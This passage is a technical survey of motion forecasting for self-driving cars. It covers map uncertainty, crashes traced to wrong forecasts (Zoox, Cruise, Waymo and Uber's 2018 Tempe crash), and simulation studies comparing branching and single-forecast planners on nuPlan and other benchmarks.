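An uncertainty estimate can warn the forecaster about a line that the mapper has drawn badly, but not about a side road that the mapper has missed, because there is no line to attach the estimate to. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) gives an example in which a leading vehicle hides an intersection from the car behind it. The online map omits the intersection, and the system wrongly forecasts that the leading vehicle will turn left. One frame later the intersection comes into view, and the system corrects the forecast.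 Map elements can also appear in one frame and vanish in the next, so the forecast may change even though the traffic hasn't.

Distillation can give a mapper better guesses about hidden areas. In *AMap* (2025), the teacher also receives images taken further along the road, while the student has only the current ones. On Argoverse 2, this raised the student's score for the area ahead by 2.5 points. As with MFTP, the student learns what usually lies ahead, so it cannot know what is behind a particular lorry. *MapKD* (2025) uses a teacher that receives lidar data and stored maps to train a student that draws its map from cameras alone.

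Estimating uncertainty adds little computation compared with drawing the map. MapTR and HiVT together ran at 17.9 frames per second on one graphics card, or 56 ms per frame. Zhang and colleagues' additions for uncertainty slowed this to 15.1 frames per second, or 66 ms per frame.

Two benchmarks test how well mappers work with damaged sensor data. *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) applies 16 types of damage to nuScenes recordings at three levels of severity, along with 13 combinations of camera and lidar failures. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) tests mappers that combine cameras and lidar, under conditions that include simulated snow and the loss of all camera images. Both score only the drawn map, so they don't measure how much a failed camera would change a forecast, such as the predicted path of an oncoming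 car.

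## Crashes traced to a wrong forecast

On 8 April 2025 an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, hit a car in Las Vegas. The car had edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that forecast and could not stop in time when the forecast proved wrong.

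### A swerve towards a stopped car

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) reproduces the report that Zoox was required to send NHTSA about a robotaxi crash. The robotaxi was heading east in the right-hand lane when a car seemed to begin a left turn across the road in front of it. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, which would have taken it behind the car. But the car stopped abruptly in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard and struck its left front corner.

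By this account the car never got past the shoulder lane, so the robotaxi might have missed it by staying in its own lane, though Zoox does not say this. If that is right, the forecast did harm both by delaying the braking and by making the robotaxi steer towards the car.

Zoox described the car as creeping forward in its recall report, but as "quickly approaching the lane" in a website statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*. Forecasting a high probability that the car would pull out would be more reasonable if it approached quickly. Zoox first reported no injuries, then updated its crash report in June 2025 to add that the other driver claimed neck, back and wrist pain.

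A car nosing out of a driveway has at least two plausible futures, pulling out and stopping. The word "confident" suggests that Zoox's forecaster put too much probability on pulling out. Distance scores such as minFDE ignore probabilities, so they would miss this kind of error. Alternatively, the forecaster may not have considered stopping at all, which would have made it just as confident that the car would pull out. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), describes the error only as "an inaccurate prediction".

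A map would have helped little. It can show the driveway and the rule that a car leaving it must give way, which is a reason to raise the probability of stopping, but it can't show whether this driver had seen the robotaxi.

### Nine days from crash to update

Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. On 10 April it concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault arose only above 40 mph, and it restarted service in areas where the top speed was lower. It confirmed the root cause on 11 April, began testing new software, and reported the crash to NHTSA on 13 April. The update reached every vehicle on public roads on 16 and 17 April.

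The recall covered 270 vehicles, both test cars with human drivers and driverless robotaxis, that had run the affected software at some point since August 2024. Zoox had already repaired them when it filed the recall. It described the remedy only as a software update that addressed the issue, without saying whether the update changed the forecaster's probabilities, added a mode, or made the planner more cautious.

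### Why the fault appeared only at speed

Zoox gave no reason for the 40 mph threshold, but stopping distance offers a likely one. Suppose a car needs half a second to register that the other car has stopped, revise its forecast and apply the brakes, and then slows at 6 m/s². From speed $v$, it stops in

$$d = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}.$$

| Speed | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
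|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 5.6 m | 10.4 m | 16 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 8.9 m | 26.6 m | 36 m |

Going from 25 to 40 mph raises the speed by 60% but more than doubles the stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the other car stops 16 m ahead, a robotaxi at 25 mph just avoids it, while one at 40 mph hits it at about 34 mph.

A forecaster can correct a wrong forecast only after the target's behaviour changes. At 25 mph the correction often comes early enough for braking to make up for the error. At 40 mph the first forecast has to be right, or the planner has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. The crash report lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, presumably after it had braked.

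### What the official documents can show

The other crashes in this section involve Waymo, Uber and Cruise, which was then General Motors' self-driving unit. Manufacturers write their own recall reports, which describe the defect, the chronology and the remedy but seldom explain how the forecaster works. Manufacturers also have an interest in calling the circumstances rare. Even a "voluntary" recall can follow a suggestion from the regulator. Cruise filed its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) after NHTSA suggested that a recall was the right way to inform the public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, wrote an independent account of the Uber crash.

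None of these companies drove with a position-only forecaster. Their cars carried cameras, lidar and radar. Uber's system ran only on routes with HD maps, and the recall in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers a map as well as software. The crashes show how a forecast can mislead a planner, but not how often a position-only forecaster would fail. In some cases, one can ask whether forecasts from tracks alone would have been better.

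A forecast may include what actually happens but give it too low a probability, as Zoox's seems to have done. In other crashes, the forecast appears to have left out what happened, the system assumed the wrong kind of motion, or it lost the tracking data it needed. Waymo's 2026 freeway recalls don't belong in this list because they concern where its own cars drove.

### A missing mode: Cruise's left turn

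On 3 June 2022 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco began an unprotected left turn, meaning one across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), an oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's system forecast that this car would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked the Cruise car hard to avoid a head-on collision. The oncoming car then left the right-turn lane, continued straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

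Stopping was safe only if the forecast was right, because a car stopped in the junction would block the oncoming car if it went straight on. Cruise did not say whether its forecast gave that possibility a low probability or left it out, but the braking makes sense only if it had almost no weight in the decision.

The lane was Cruise's stated reason for expecting a turn, and its speed was evidence against one. A car taking a tight right turn has to be down to about 15 mph. Slowing from 40 mph to 15 mph at 6 m/s² takes 23 m, so a car still doing 40 mph closer to the corner than that is probably not turning. Suppose that 95% of cars in the lane turn right and 5% go straight on illegally, and that near the corner one in a hundred of the turning cars is still doing 40 mph, against one in four of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a car at that speed will go straight on is

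$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.25}{0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 0.57.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show that a few positions in a track can outweigh even a strong rule about a lane. Cruise did not publish how far away the car was when the system made its forecast.

A map could not have helped here, and knowledge of the road layout probably contributed to the error, though it is unclear whether Cruise's system got the lane rule from a stored map or from its cameras. A position-only forecaster would not have used the rule, and a constant-velocity forecast would have correctly predicted that the car would go straight through the junction. That success would have been partly luck, because the same forecaster would be wrong about most cars in a right-turn lane.

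The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise stopped making unprotected left turns, shrank its service area, and brought the turns back gradually after a software update on 6 July. It said the new software improved its forecasts and would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The police report found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in the right-turn lane. Cruise did not mention injuries, but Shepardson (2022) reported for Reuters that the crash injured two people.

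Cruise also wrote that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With only one crash, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in five million.

### A wrong model of motion: the bus and the towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible link. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car first saw both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop, but once the bus was in the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one. When the bus began to slow, the system treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, as The Robot Report also recounts.

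The rear section was visible and slowing down, but the forecast was based on the front section, which the sensors could no longer see. If the bus was doing 5 m/s and slowed at 1.5 m/s², a forecast that assumed constant speed would place it 3 m too far ahead after two seconds and almost 7 m too far after three. Such errors are small by benchmark standards, but they are enough to cause a collision with a vehicle directly ahead.

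The fault occurred only if three things happened in order: the system saw both sections of the bus, the rear section completely blocked its view of the front, and the bus slowed down near the car within a few seconds. Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a release on 12 January, and updated the 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash. Its engineers had presumably given the system a model of articulated vehicles to forecast how they bend, and the model failed when it lost half of its input.

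A map of the road would have made no difference, because it doesn't show whether a bus is braking. The rear section's track would have shown the braking to a forecaster that was given it and used only positions, though the forecaster might not have identified the two sections as one vehicle.

Waymo had a comparable failure on 11 December 2023 in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards, and the pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it travelled at a steady angle to the truck instead of directly behind it. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was improperly driving straight on in a shared centre turn lane, and the pickup was partly in the travel lane beside it. A Waymo car in that travel lane came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

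Neither car had riders, the relative speeds were low, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which led Waymo's cars to forecast the pickup's motion wrongly. It does not describe the forecasts. The cars may have made the usual assumption that a vehicle moves along the line in which it points. For a pickup moving at 10 m/s and angled at 15° to the road, that assumption gives a sideways drift of 2.6 m/s. The forecast would soon put the pickup outside the Waymo car's lane, or further into it, although the real pickup was not drifting.

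Every car in the fleet ran the same software, so a scene that caused a wrong forecast in one car was likely to cause the same error in another, as the second collision shows. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

An HD map would not have helped with the pickup's angle, and it would have suggested the wrong path for the tow truck, since a vehicle in a turn lane normally turns. The pickup's centre moved steadily along the road, so a constant-velocity forecast from its past positions would probably have been close. But a track of centre points doesn't show that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane, so the planner would still have needed the vehicle's outline from the sensors.

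### A lost track: Tempe, 2018

The most serious and best documented of these crashes happened on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo SUV with a human operator at the wheel. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian or forecast her path correctly.

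NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains why. Uber's system forecast an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's past positions. An object of unknown class had no goal either, so the system treated it as stationary. The table lists how the system classified the woman and forecast her path as she crossed.

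| Time before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
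| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Each time the system changed her class, it had only one position to work from, so it could not calculate her velocity. When a class held long enough for a track to build up, the system still predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it, because it assumed her goal was to follow the lane. By the calculation used for Zoox, a car at this speed stops in about 43 m. The SUV was roughly 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, so it could still have stopped. At 1.2 seconds before impact it was about 22 m away, and stopping would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use.

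The planner made things worse. 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer right around an object it took to be stationary, but 0.3 seconds later the woman had moved too far for steering right to avoid her. The system then held back its braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The SUV hit her at 39 mph.

The NTSB also found that Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so for most of her approach the system did not forecast that she might cross. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast a crossing from the person's velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

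The NTSB judged the probable cause to be the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, rather than the wrong forecast. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of its operators. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

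NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the SUV's HD map, which included lane markings, curbs and traffic signals. A better map would not have saved the woman, since no map shows that someone will cross where there is no crossing. The mapped lanes may have supported the wrong forecast, because the system inferred road users' goals from the direction of traffic in each lane. An unbroken track of her movement might have helped. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 5.5 m in 3.9 seconds, so a constant-velocity forecast made 3.9 seconds before impact could have placed her in the SUV's path while it was still about 74 m away.

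After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new software would have recognised the pedestrian from 88 m away, forecast that she would cross, and begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the test itself, and the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping past positions because the software contained other changes too.

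Automated driving systems still lose track of people at close range. On 8 May 2025, an electric scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a car moving off from a stop could fail to keep detecting someone lying right next to it. The company recalled 270 vehicles, the same number as in its recall a few weeks earlier. This was a detection failure, but it also affects forecasting because a car can't forecast the movement of someone it no longer detects.

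### Braking for something that doesn't happen

If a company responded to these crashes by making its cars brake whenever a dangerous future is possible, the cars could stop in another driver's path, as Cruise's did during its left turn, or be hit by traffic behind them. Shepardson reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox in May 2024 after two of its vehicles braked unexpectedly and motorcyclists ran into them from behind. NHTSA later concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Zoox recalled its software over the braking in March 2025, less than a month before the crash at the driveway.

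Unexpected braking can have causes other than a bad forecast, so these four collisions are weaker evidence about forecasting than the crashes above. A planner that reacts to every unlikely mode will brake often, but one that ignores unlikely modes will sometimes be unprepared when one happens, as Zoox's was in Las Vegas. The next section covers planners that try to avoid this tradeoff by hedging between modes.

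## What forecast errors do to a planner in simulation

A simulator can run one traffic scene many times with a different forecaster each time, which is impossible with a real event like the Las Vegas crash. In 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues did this with eight forecasters and two planners in the nuPlan simulator, using scenes from recorded driving, and measured how the planner's car drove. In this closed-loop testing, the planner acts on each forecast, its car moves, and the next forecast starts from the new situation.

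### Planning for one future

The single-forecast planner uses only the most probable mode for each road user. It searches for the steering and acceleration that take its own car furthest along the route, with penalties for leaving the route, jerky control and coming close to a forecast path. The car carries out the start of the plan, and a tenth of a second later the planner starts again with a new forecast. The approach relies on this frequent replanning to correct for wrong forecasts.

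Suppose the planner's car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) and another car is creeping out of a driveway 30 m ahead. The forecast gives a 60% chance that the other car will stay at the edge of the road and a 40% chance that it will pull out and block the lane. The planner's car can brake at up to 6 m/s².

The planner picks "stays" and holds its speed. If the other car pulls out one second later, the own car has 15 m left but needs almost 19 m to stop, so it hits the other car at about 6.7 m/s (15 mph). A planner could instead make one plan that is safe for both modes, but it would have to brake at 3.75 m/s² from the start for a car that will probably stay where it is.

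### Keeping a plan for each future

A branching planner makes a separate plan for each possible future, but all the plans must start the same way. In the example, it can brake gently, at 1.3 m/s², for the first second. If the other car then pulls out, braking at 6 m/s² stops the planner's car just in time.

| Planner | Braking in the first second | Speed after one second | If the other car then pulls out |
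|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast ("stays") | None | 15 m/s | Collision |
| One plan for both modes | 3.75 m/s² | 11.3 m/s | Stops in time |
| Branching | 1.3 m/s² | 13.7 m/s | Stops in time |

If the other car stays put, the branching planner loses about a tenth of a second. Its advantage comes from accounting for the extra information it should have a second later.

Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, describe the branching planner used in the nuPlan test. It solves one optimisation problem for all the branches:

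$$\min \sum_{s} \pi_s \sum_{k} J(\mathbf{z}_{k,s}, \mathbf{u}_{k,s}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{u}_{k,s} = \mathbf{u}_{k,s'} \ \text{ for all } k \le k_b.$$

$\pi_s$ is the probability of branch $s$, and $J$ is the cost of the own car's state $\mathbf{z}$ and controls $\mathbf{u}$ at step $k$. The condition on the right keeps the controls the same in every branch until step $k_b$, when the planner commits to one branch.

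The probabilities affect only the cost function. Each branch must avoid its own forecast however unlikely it is, so a 5% chance of a vehicle pulling out limits the first second of the plan as much as a 40% chance would. This helps when the forecast gives a mode too low a probability, as Zoox's seems to have done, but not when it omits the mode.

A branch for every mode would take too long to compute, so the planner groups the modes by what they mean for the own car:

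1. For each mode, it computes a corridor, the stretch of road that the own car could reach at each moment without touching the forecast vehicle.
2. It compares corridors step by step, dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, and multiplies the results over all 40 steps of the plan. If the product is above a threshold, it merges the two corridors into the part they share, which is safe for both modes.
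3. It works out how long the own car can wait before one of the remaining corridors is out of reach.

Two forecasts that put the creeping car's stopping point half a metre apart would probably share a branch, but a forecast that it stays and one that it pulls out would not. The corridors also simplify the optimisation by reducing the number of constraints. With twelve other road users and two branches, they need 320, compared with about 3,000 for the earlier planner in *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (2024).

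A planner that waits longer before choosing gets more information but has to brake harder. To keep both options open for two seconds in the example, the planner's car would have to brake at about 3.2 m/s², almost as hard as if it planned for both modes at once. In one simulated junction, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to be sure enough of the other vehicles' intentions, but the more ambitious corridor would no longer be available after 0.9 seconds, so it switched to a more cautious corridor that allowed the longer wait.

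The team compared planners in 100 random merges with three other vehicles, which reacted to the planner's car. All the planners used the same map-based forecaster, Motion Transformer (MTR).

| Planner | Completed merges | Abandoned merges | Collisions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 87 | 7 | 6 | 36 ms |
| One plan for four modes | 87 | 13 | 0 | 64 ms |
| Branching, four modes, no corridors | 92 | 7 | 1 | 233 ms |
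| Branching with corridors | 96 | 4 | 0 | 64 ms |

The single plan for four modes avoided collisions by abandoning the merge more often, while the branching planner with corridors also avoided collisions but completed more merges. The differences are only a few runs in a hundred, and the planner's designers ran the test.

### Fifty scenes in nuPlan

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so for the nuPlan test Bouzidi and colleagues picked 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which the own car and another road user would arrive within three seconds of each other at the point where their paths meet. The scenes include merges, lane changes, junctions and pedestrian crossings. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the own car did.

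Six of the forecasters were neural networks that used maps: MTR, Wayformer, Autobot, and a smaller version of each. The team trained them on four datasets other than nuPlan. The seventh was a kinematic model, and the eighth was an "oracle" that supplied the recorded future.

The table gives each forecaster's final error in these scenes, with up to six predicted paths. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and safety. A scene scores zero if the planner's car causes a collision or leaves the road.

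| Forecaster | minFDE | Collisions, single-forecast planner | Score | Collisions, branching planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 2.20 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 2.31 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 1.95 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 1.99 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| Autobot | 2.47 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
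| Autobot-Mini | 2.59 m | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic | 8.22 m (one path), 4.00 m (six) | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of forecaster. The branching planner had fewer collisions with every forecaster, 19 in 400 runs against 55 for the single-forecast planner. It also drove about 1 m/s slower on average, so some of the reduction in collisions probably came from its lower speed.

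Some of the gain must come from a part of the planner other than hedging, perhaps the corridors. With perfect foresight, the planner has only one future and so nothing to hedge between, yet collisions still fell from 12% to 2%. The merging test is better evidence for branching itself, because the version without corridors also had fewer collisions than the single-forecast planner.

The differences between forecasters are small, given that each of the fifty scenes accounts for 2 percentage points. The single-forecast planner collided in six scenes with perfect foresight and in nine with kinematic forecasts. Six collisions are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 24%, and nine with about 9% to 31%. With the branching planner, the comparison is one collision against two.

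With the branching planner, kinematic forecasts led to the lowest score (0.748), the lowest speed and the jerkiest driving. The poor forecasts seem to have reduced speed and comfort more than they increased collisions. With the single-forecast planner, the kinematic forecaster tied with both versions of MTR for the best score after perfect foresight, but it had the most collisions.

The results have one kinematic row for both planners, and Bouzidi and colleagues don't state which kinematic forecaster each planner used. The single-forecast planner presumably received the constant-velocity forecast, because it can use only one path. The branching planner presumably received the six kinematic guesses, which the team created to match the six modes of the neural networks. If so, the two kinematic results differ in both planner and forecast.

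### Smaller networks drove as well

MTR-Mini has 9.3 million parameters, 86% fewer than MTR's 65.2 million. With the branching planner, it scored higher (0.850 against 0.818) and collided in one scene, while MTR collided in four. With the single-forecast planner, the scores were equal, but MTR-Mini collided in eight scenes and MTR in six. The collision counts support only the claim that the smaller network did not drive noticeably worse, not Bouzidi and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently drives better.

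The other two pairs gave similar results. The branching planner drove well until the average forecast error reached about 1.3 m, and all six networks had errors below that. Once forecasts are accurate enough for the planner to choose the right manoeuvre, a few more centimetres of accuracy may make no difference.

### Forecasts that jump

The creeping car also shows why a forecast's steadiness can matter. Suppose the forecast probability that the car will pull out wavers between 48% and 52% as it edges forward. Each time the probability crosses 50%, the single-forecast planner switches between holding speed and braking. The branching planner always plans for both modes, so a change in which one is more likely hardly affects it.

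Bouzidi and colleagues measured steadiness by taking two successive forecasts of a vehicle's position at the same future moment and dividing the distance between them by the vehicle's speed. In the junction example from the first section, a switch from straight on to a left turn moves the endpoint by 19.2 m, which gives 1.9 at 10 m/s. Dividing by speed gives more weight to shifts in the forecasts for slow vehicles, so a 2 m shift for a car moving at 1 m/s counts as much as a 20 m shift at 10 m/s.

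Autobot and Autobot-Mini were the least steady, at 5.5 and 6.1, compared with 2.6 to 3.2 for the other networks and about 1 for the kinematic forecasts. The two Autobot networks also had by far the lowest scores with the single-forecast planner. Steadiness would explain how the kinematic forecaster matched MTR despite much larger errors. But the Autobot networks also gave the true path the lowest likelihood, so the test can't separate the effect of unsteady forecasts from that of badly estimated uncertainty.

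Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, found only a weak relation between forecast steadiness and driving performance with two other planners. One of them, DESPOT, considers many possible futures, so a change in their ranking should affect it less. Steadiness probably matters most to a planner that commits to the top-ranked path for several seconds.

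### Learned position-only forecasters in the loop

The nuPlan test included no learned position-only forecaster, so its only evidence about forecasting without a map comes from kinematic forecasts. Tran and colleagues tested two such learned forecasters in another simulator, SUMMIT, where other road users react to the planner's car. They used an LSTM that takes only the target's track and Social LSTM, which also uses the neighbours' tracks. They ran 50 scenarios for each forecaster and combined safety, speed and smoothness into a score from 0 to 1.

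The table shows the results with DESPOT. In the middle and right-hand columns, the simulation ran slower than real time, which gave the planner more time to compute.

| Forecaster | Uses a map | Real time | 10 times slower | 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | No | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | No | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | No | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
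| Social LSTM | No | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | Yes | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | Yes | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |

The position-only LSTM drove slightly better than both map-based networks at every speed. In real time, the kinematic forecasters clearly did best because DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, and they take a millisecond while the networks take 10 to 24. The smaller gaps, of one to three hundredths, could easily be due to chance.

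This shows that a position-only network can support reasonable driving in simulation, but both networks are old designs that output a single path. CRAT-Pred and GCERT test their forecasters only on recorded motion, so nobody knows how a planner would drive with them.

### Constant velocity on nuPlan

Simple forecasts had already done well on nuPlan in 2023. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that uses a constant-velocity forecast for every other road user. The planner follows the centreline of its lane and considers 15 options, combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each option for four seconds, scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best option would lead to a collision within two seconds,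 it brakes hard.

On 1,118 scenes, PDM-Closed scored 93 out of 100 with replayed traffic and 92 with reacting traffic. The best learned planner in that comparison scored 73 and 72. An early planner that combined PDM-Closed with GC-PGP, an existing learned planner, won the 2023 nuPlan competition. PDM-Closed still scored slightly higher than *MDG*, a learned planner released in 2025.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, gave PDM-Closed the true future of the replayed traffic. Its score rose only from 92.8 to 93.8, so better forecasts could add at most about one point. One reason may be that the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan to steer the car, and constant-velocity forecasts are fairly accurate over that time. Most of the scenes are also easy.

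Forecasts still matter. In a test by Dauner and colleagues, removing them lowered the planner PDM-Closed's score in reacting traffic from 92 to 86. Distelzweig and colleagues measured a fall to 40, but they removed the forecasts by setting every future position to zero, which may have given the planner false positions.

On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes with jaywalkers, parked vehicles and lane changes in dense traffic, PDM-Closed scored 42. Distelzweig and colleagues raised this to 64 by adding options in the neighbouring lanes along the route. The same number of options in the current lane gave 43. The planner scored low in these scenes mostly because it had no good manoeuvre to choose from.

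PDM-Closed gets its lanes from an HD map and every vehicle's exact speed and heading from the simulator. Its results therefore support using simple forecasts in a car that has an HD map, but they don't show that such forecasts work without one.

### When accurate paths mean worse driving

Planning research has a related mismatch between open-loop scores, which measure how closely a planner matches the human driver's path, and closed-loop scores, which measure how well it drives in simulation. Many learned planners train by imitation, learning to forecast the path that the human driver took. Dauner and colleagues built one that received only the lane's centreline and the car's recent motion. It scored 86 open-loop but only 50 to 54 closed-loop, while PDM-Closed scored 42 open-loop and over 90 closed-loop. Small errors moved the learned planner to positions that its training data did not cover,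 where it made larger errors until it left the road.

Later studies found the same pattern. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (median distance 1.2 m) than plans from successful runs (2.0 m). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With only seven planners, that is indistinguishable from no relation.

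Wang and colleagues found a much stronger correlation, 0.90 across eight planners, for the open-loop score of the NAVSIM benchmark. This score measures whether the planned path avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress, rather than how closely it matches a human's path. Open-loop tests can therefore be informative if they measure what matters for driving.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained networks of one design at many sizes on 447,000 hours of driving, and the larger networks did better both on recorded data and in closed-loop simulation. Open-loop distance scores and simulated driving both improved as the training loss fell, meaning that a network gave more probability to what happened. Wang and colleagues reconcile the findings by noting that the relation holds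 within one family of networks but not between designs. Bouzidi and colleagues' three pairs don't fit this explanation neatly, although 50 scenes may be too few to show a small benefit from size.

These studies concern the car's own planned path, whereas Tran and colleagues tested forecasts of other road users. Average forecast error on recorded data did not predict how well the car drove. With the DESPOT planner, the car even seemed to drive better when the forecasts had larger errors, though that relation was not statistically reliable. Error measured in the simulator, while the car was using the forecasts to drive, predicted driving performance much better. Different forecasts make the car behave differently, other road users respond, and the forecaster then faces situations that are not in the recordings.

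### When other drivers react

Cars in replayed traffic do not respond to the planner's car, which can make a planner look worse or better than it is. If the planner's car slows down, a recorded car may run into it, although a real driver would have braked. Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a gap may also open at a merge because a human driver made room during the recording, so a planner that merely waits will look skilful.

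nuPlan's reacting traffic is only a partial remedy. Its vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and stay on their lane's centreline. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with learned drivers that yield and steer around the own car. PDM-Closed's score barely changed on the easier scenes, from 91.6 to 90.6, but fell from 75.2 to 67.3 on the harder ones. Some of its success therefore seems to have depended on simple traffic.

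Reactions also change what a forecast means. Suppose the creeping driver pulls out 10% of the time if the own car holds its speed, and 70% of the time if it brakes, because braking looks like an invitation. Let $S$ be the observed tracks, $Y$ the other car's future and $E$ the own car's plan. A forecaster that ignores $E$ learns the average over what drivers did in its training data:

$$p(Y \mid S) = \sum_{E} p(E \mid S)\, p(Y \mid S, E).$$

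If drivers in the recordings held their speed 80% of the time, the forecast is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70% = 22%. This is too high for a car that holds its speed (10%) and far too low for one that brakes (70%). The gentle braking that keeps the branching planner's options open could encourage the other driver to pull out. Simulations that replay recorded traffic would never show this effect.

A conditional forecaster estimates $p(Y \mid S, E)$ for each plan $E$ that the planner's car might follow. *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021) uses this idea in a branching planner, so the probability of each branch depends on what the planner's car does. *Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (2024) uses conditional forecasts to monitor the safety of a plan the network has already made.

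Distelzweig and colleagues tested DTPP, a planner that builds a tree of possible paths for the car it controls. For each path, DTPP forecasts how other road users would respond. It then ranks the paths with a learned cost function and extends the best ones in a second stage. In reacting traffic it scored 68, while PDM-Closed scored 92 with fixed constant-velocity forecasts. When they gave DTPP the true responses, its score fell to 64, probably because the cost function had adapted to the flaws in DTPP's own forecasts. Predicting reactions also offers little benefit in IDM traffic.

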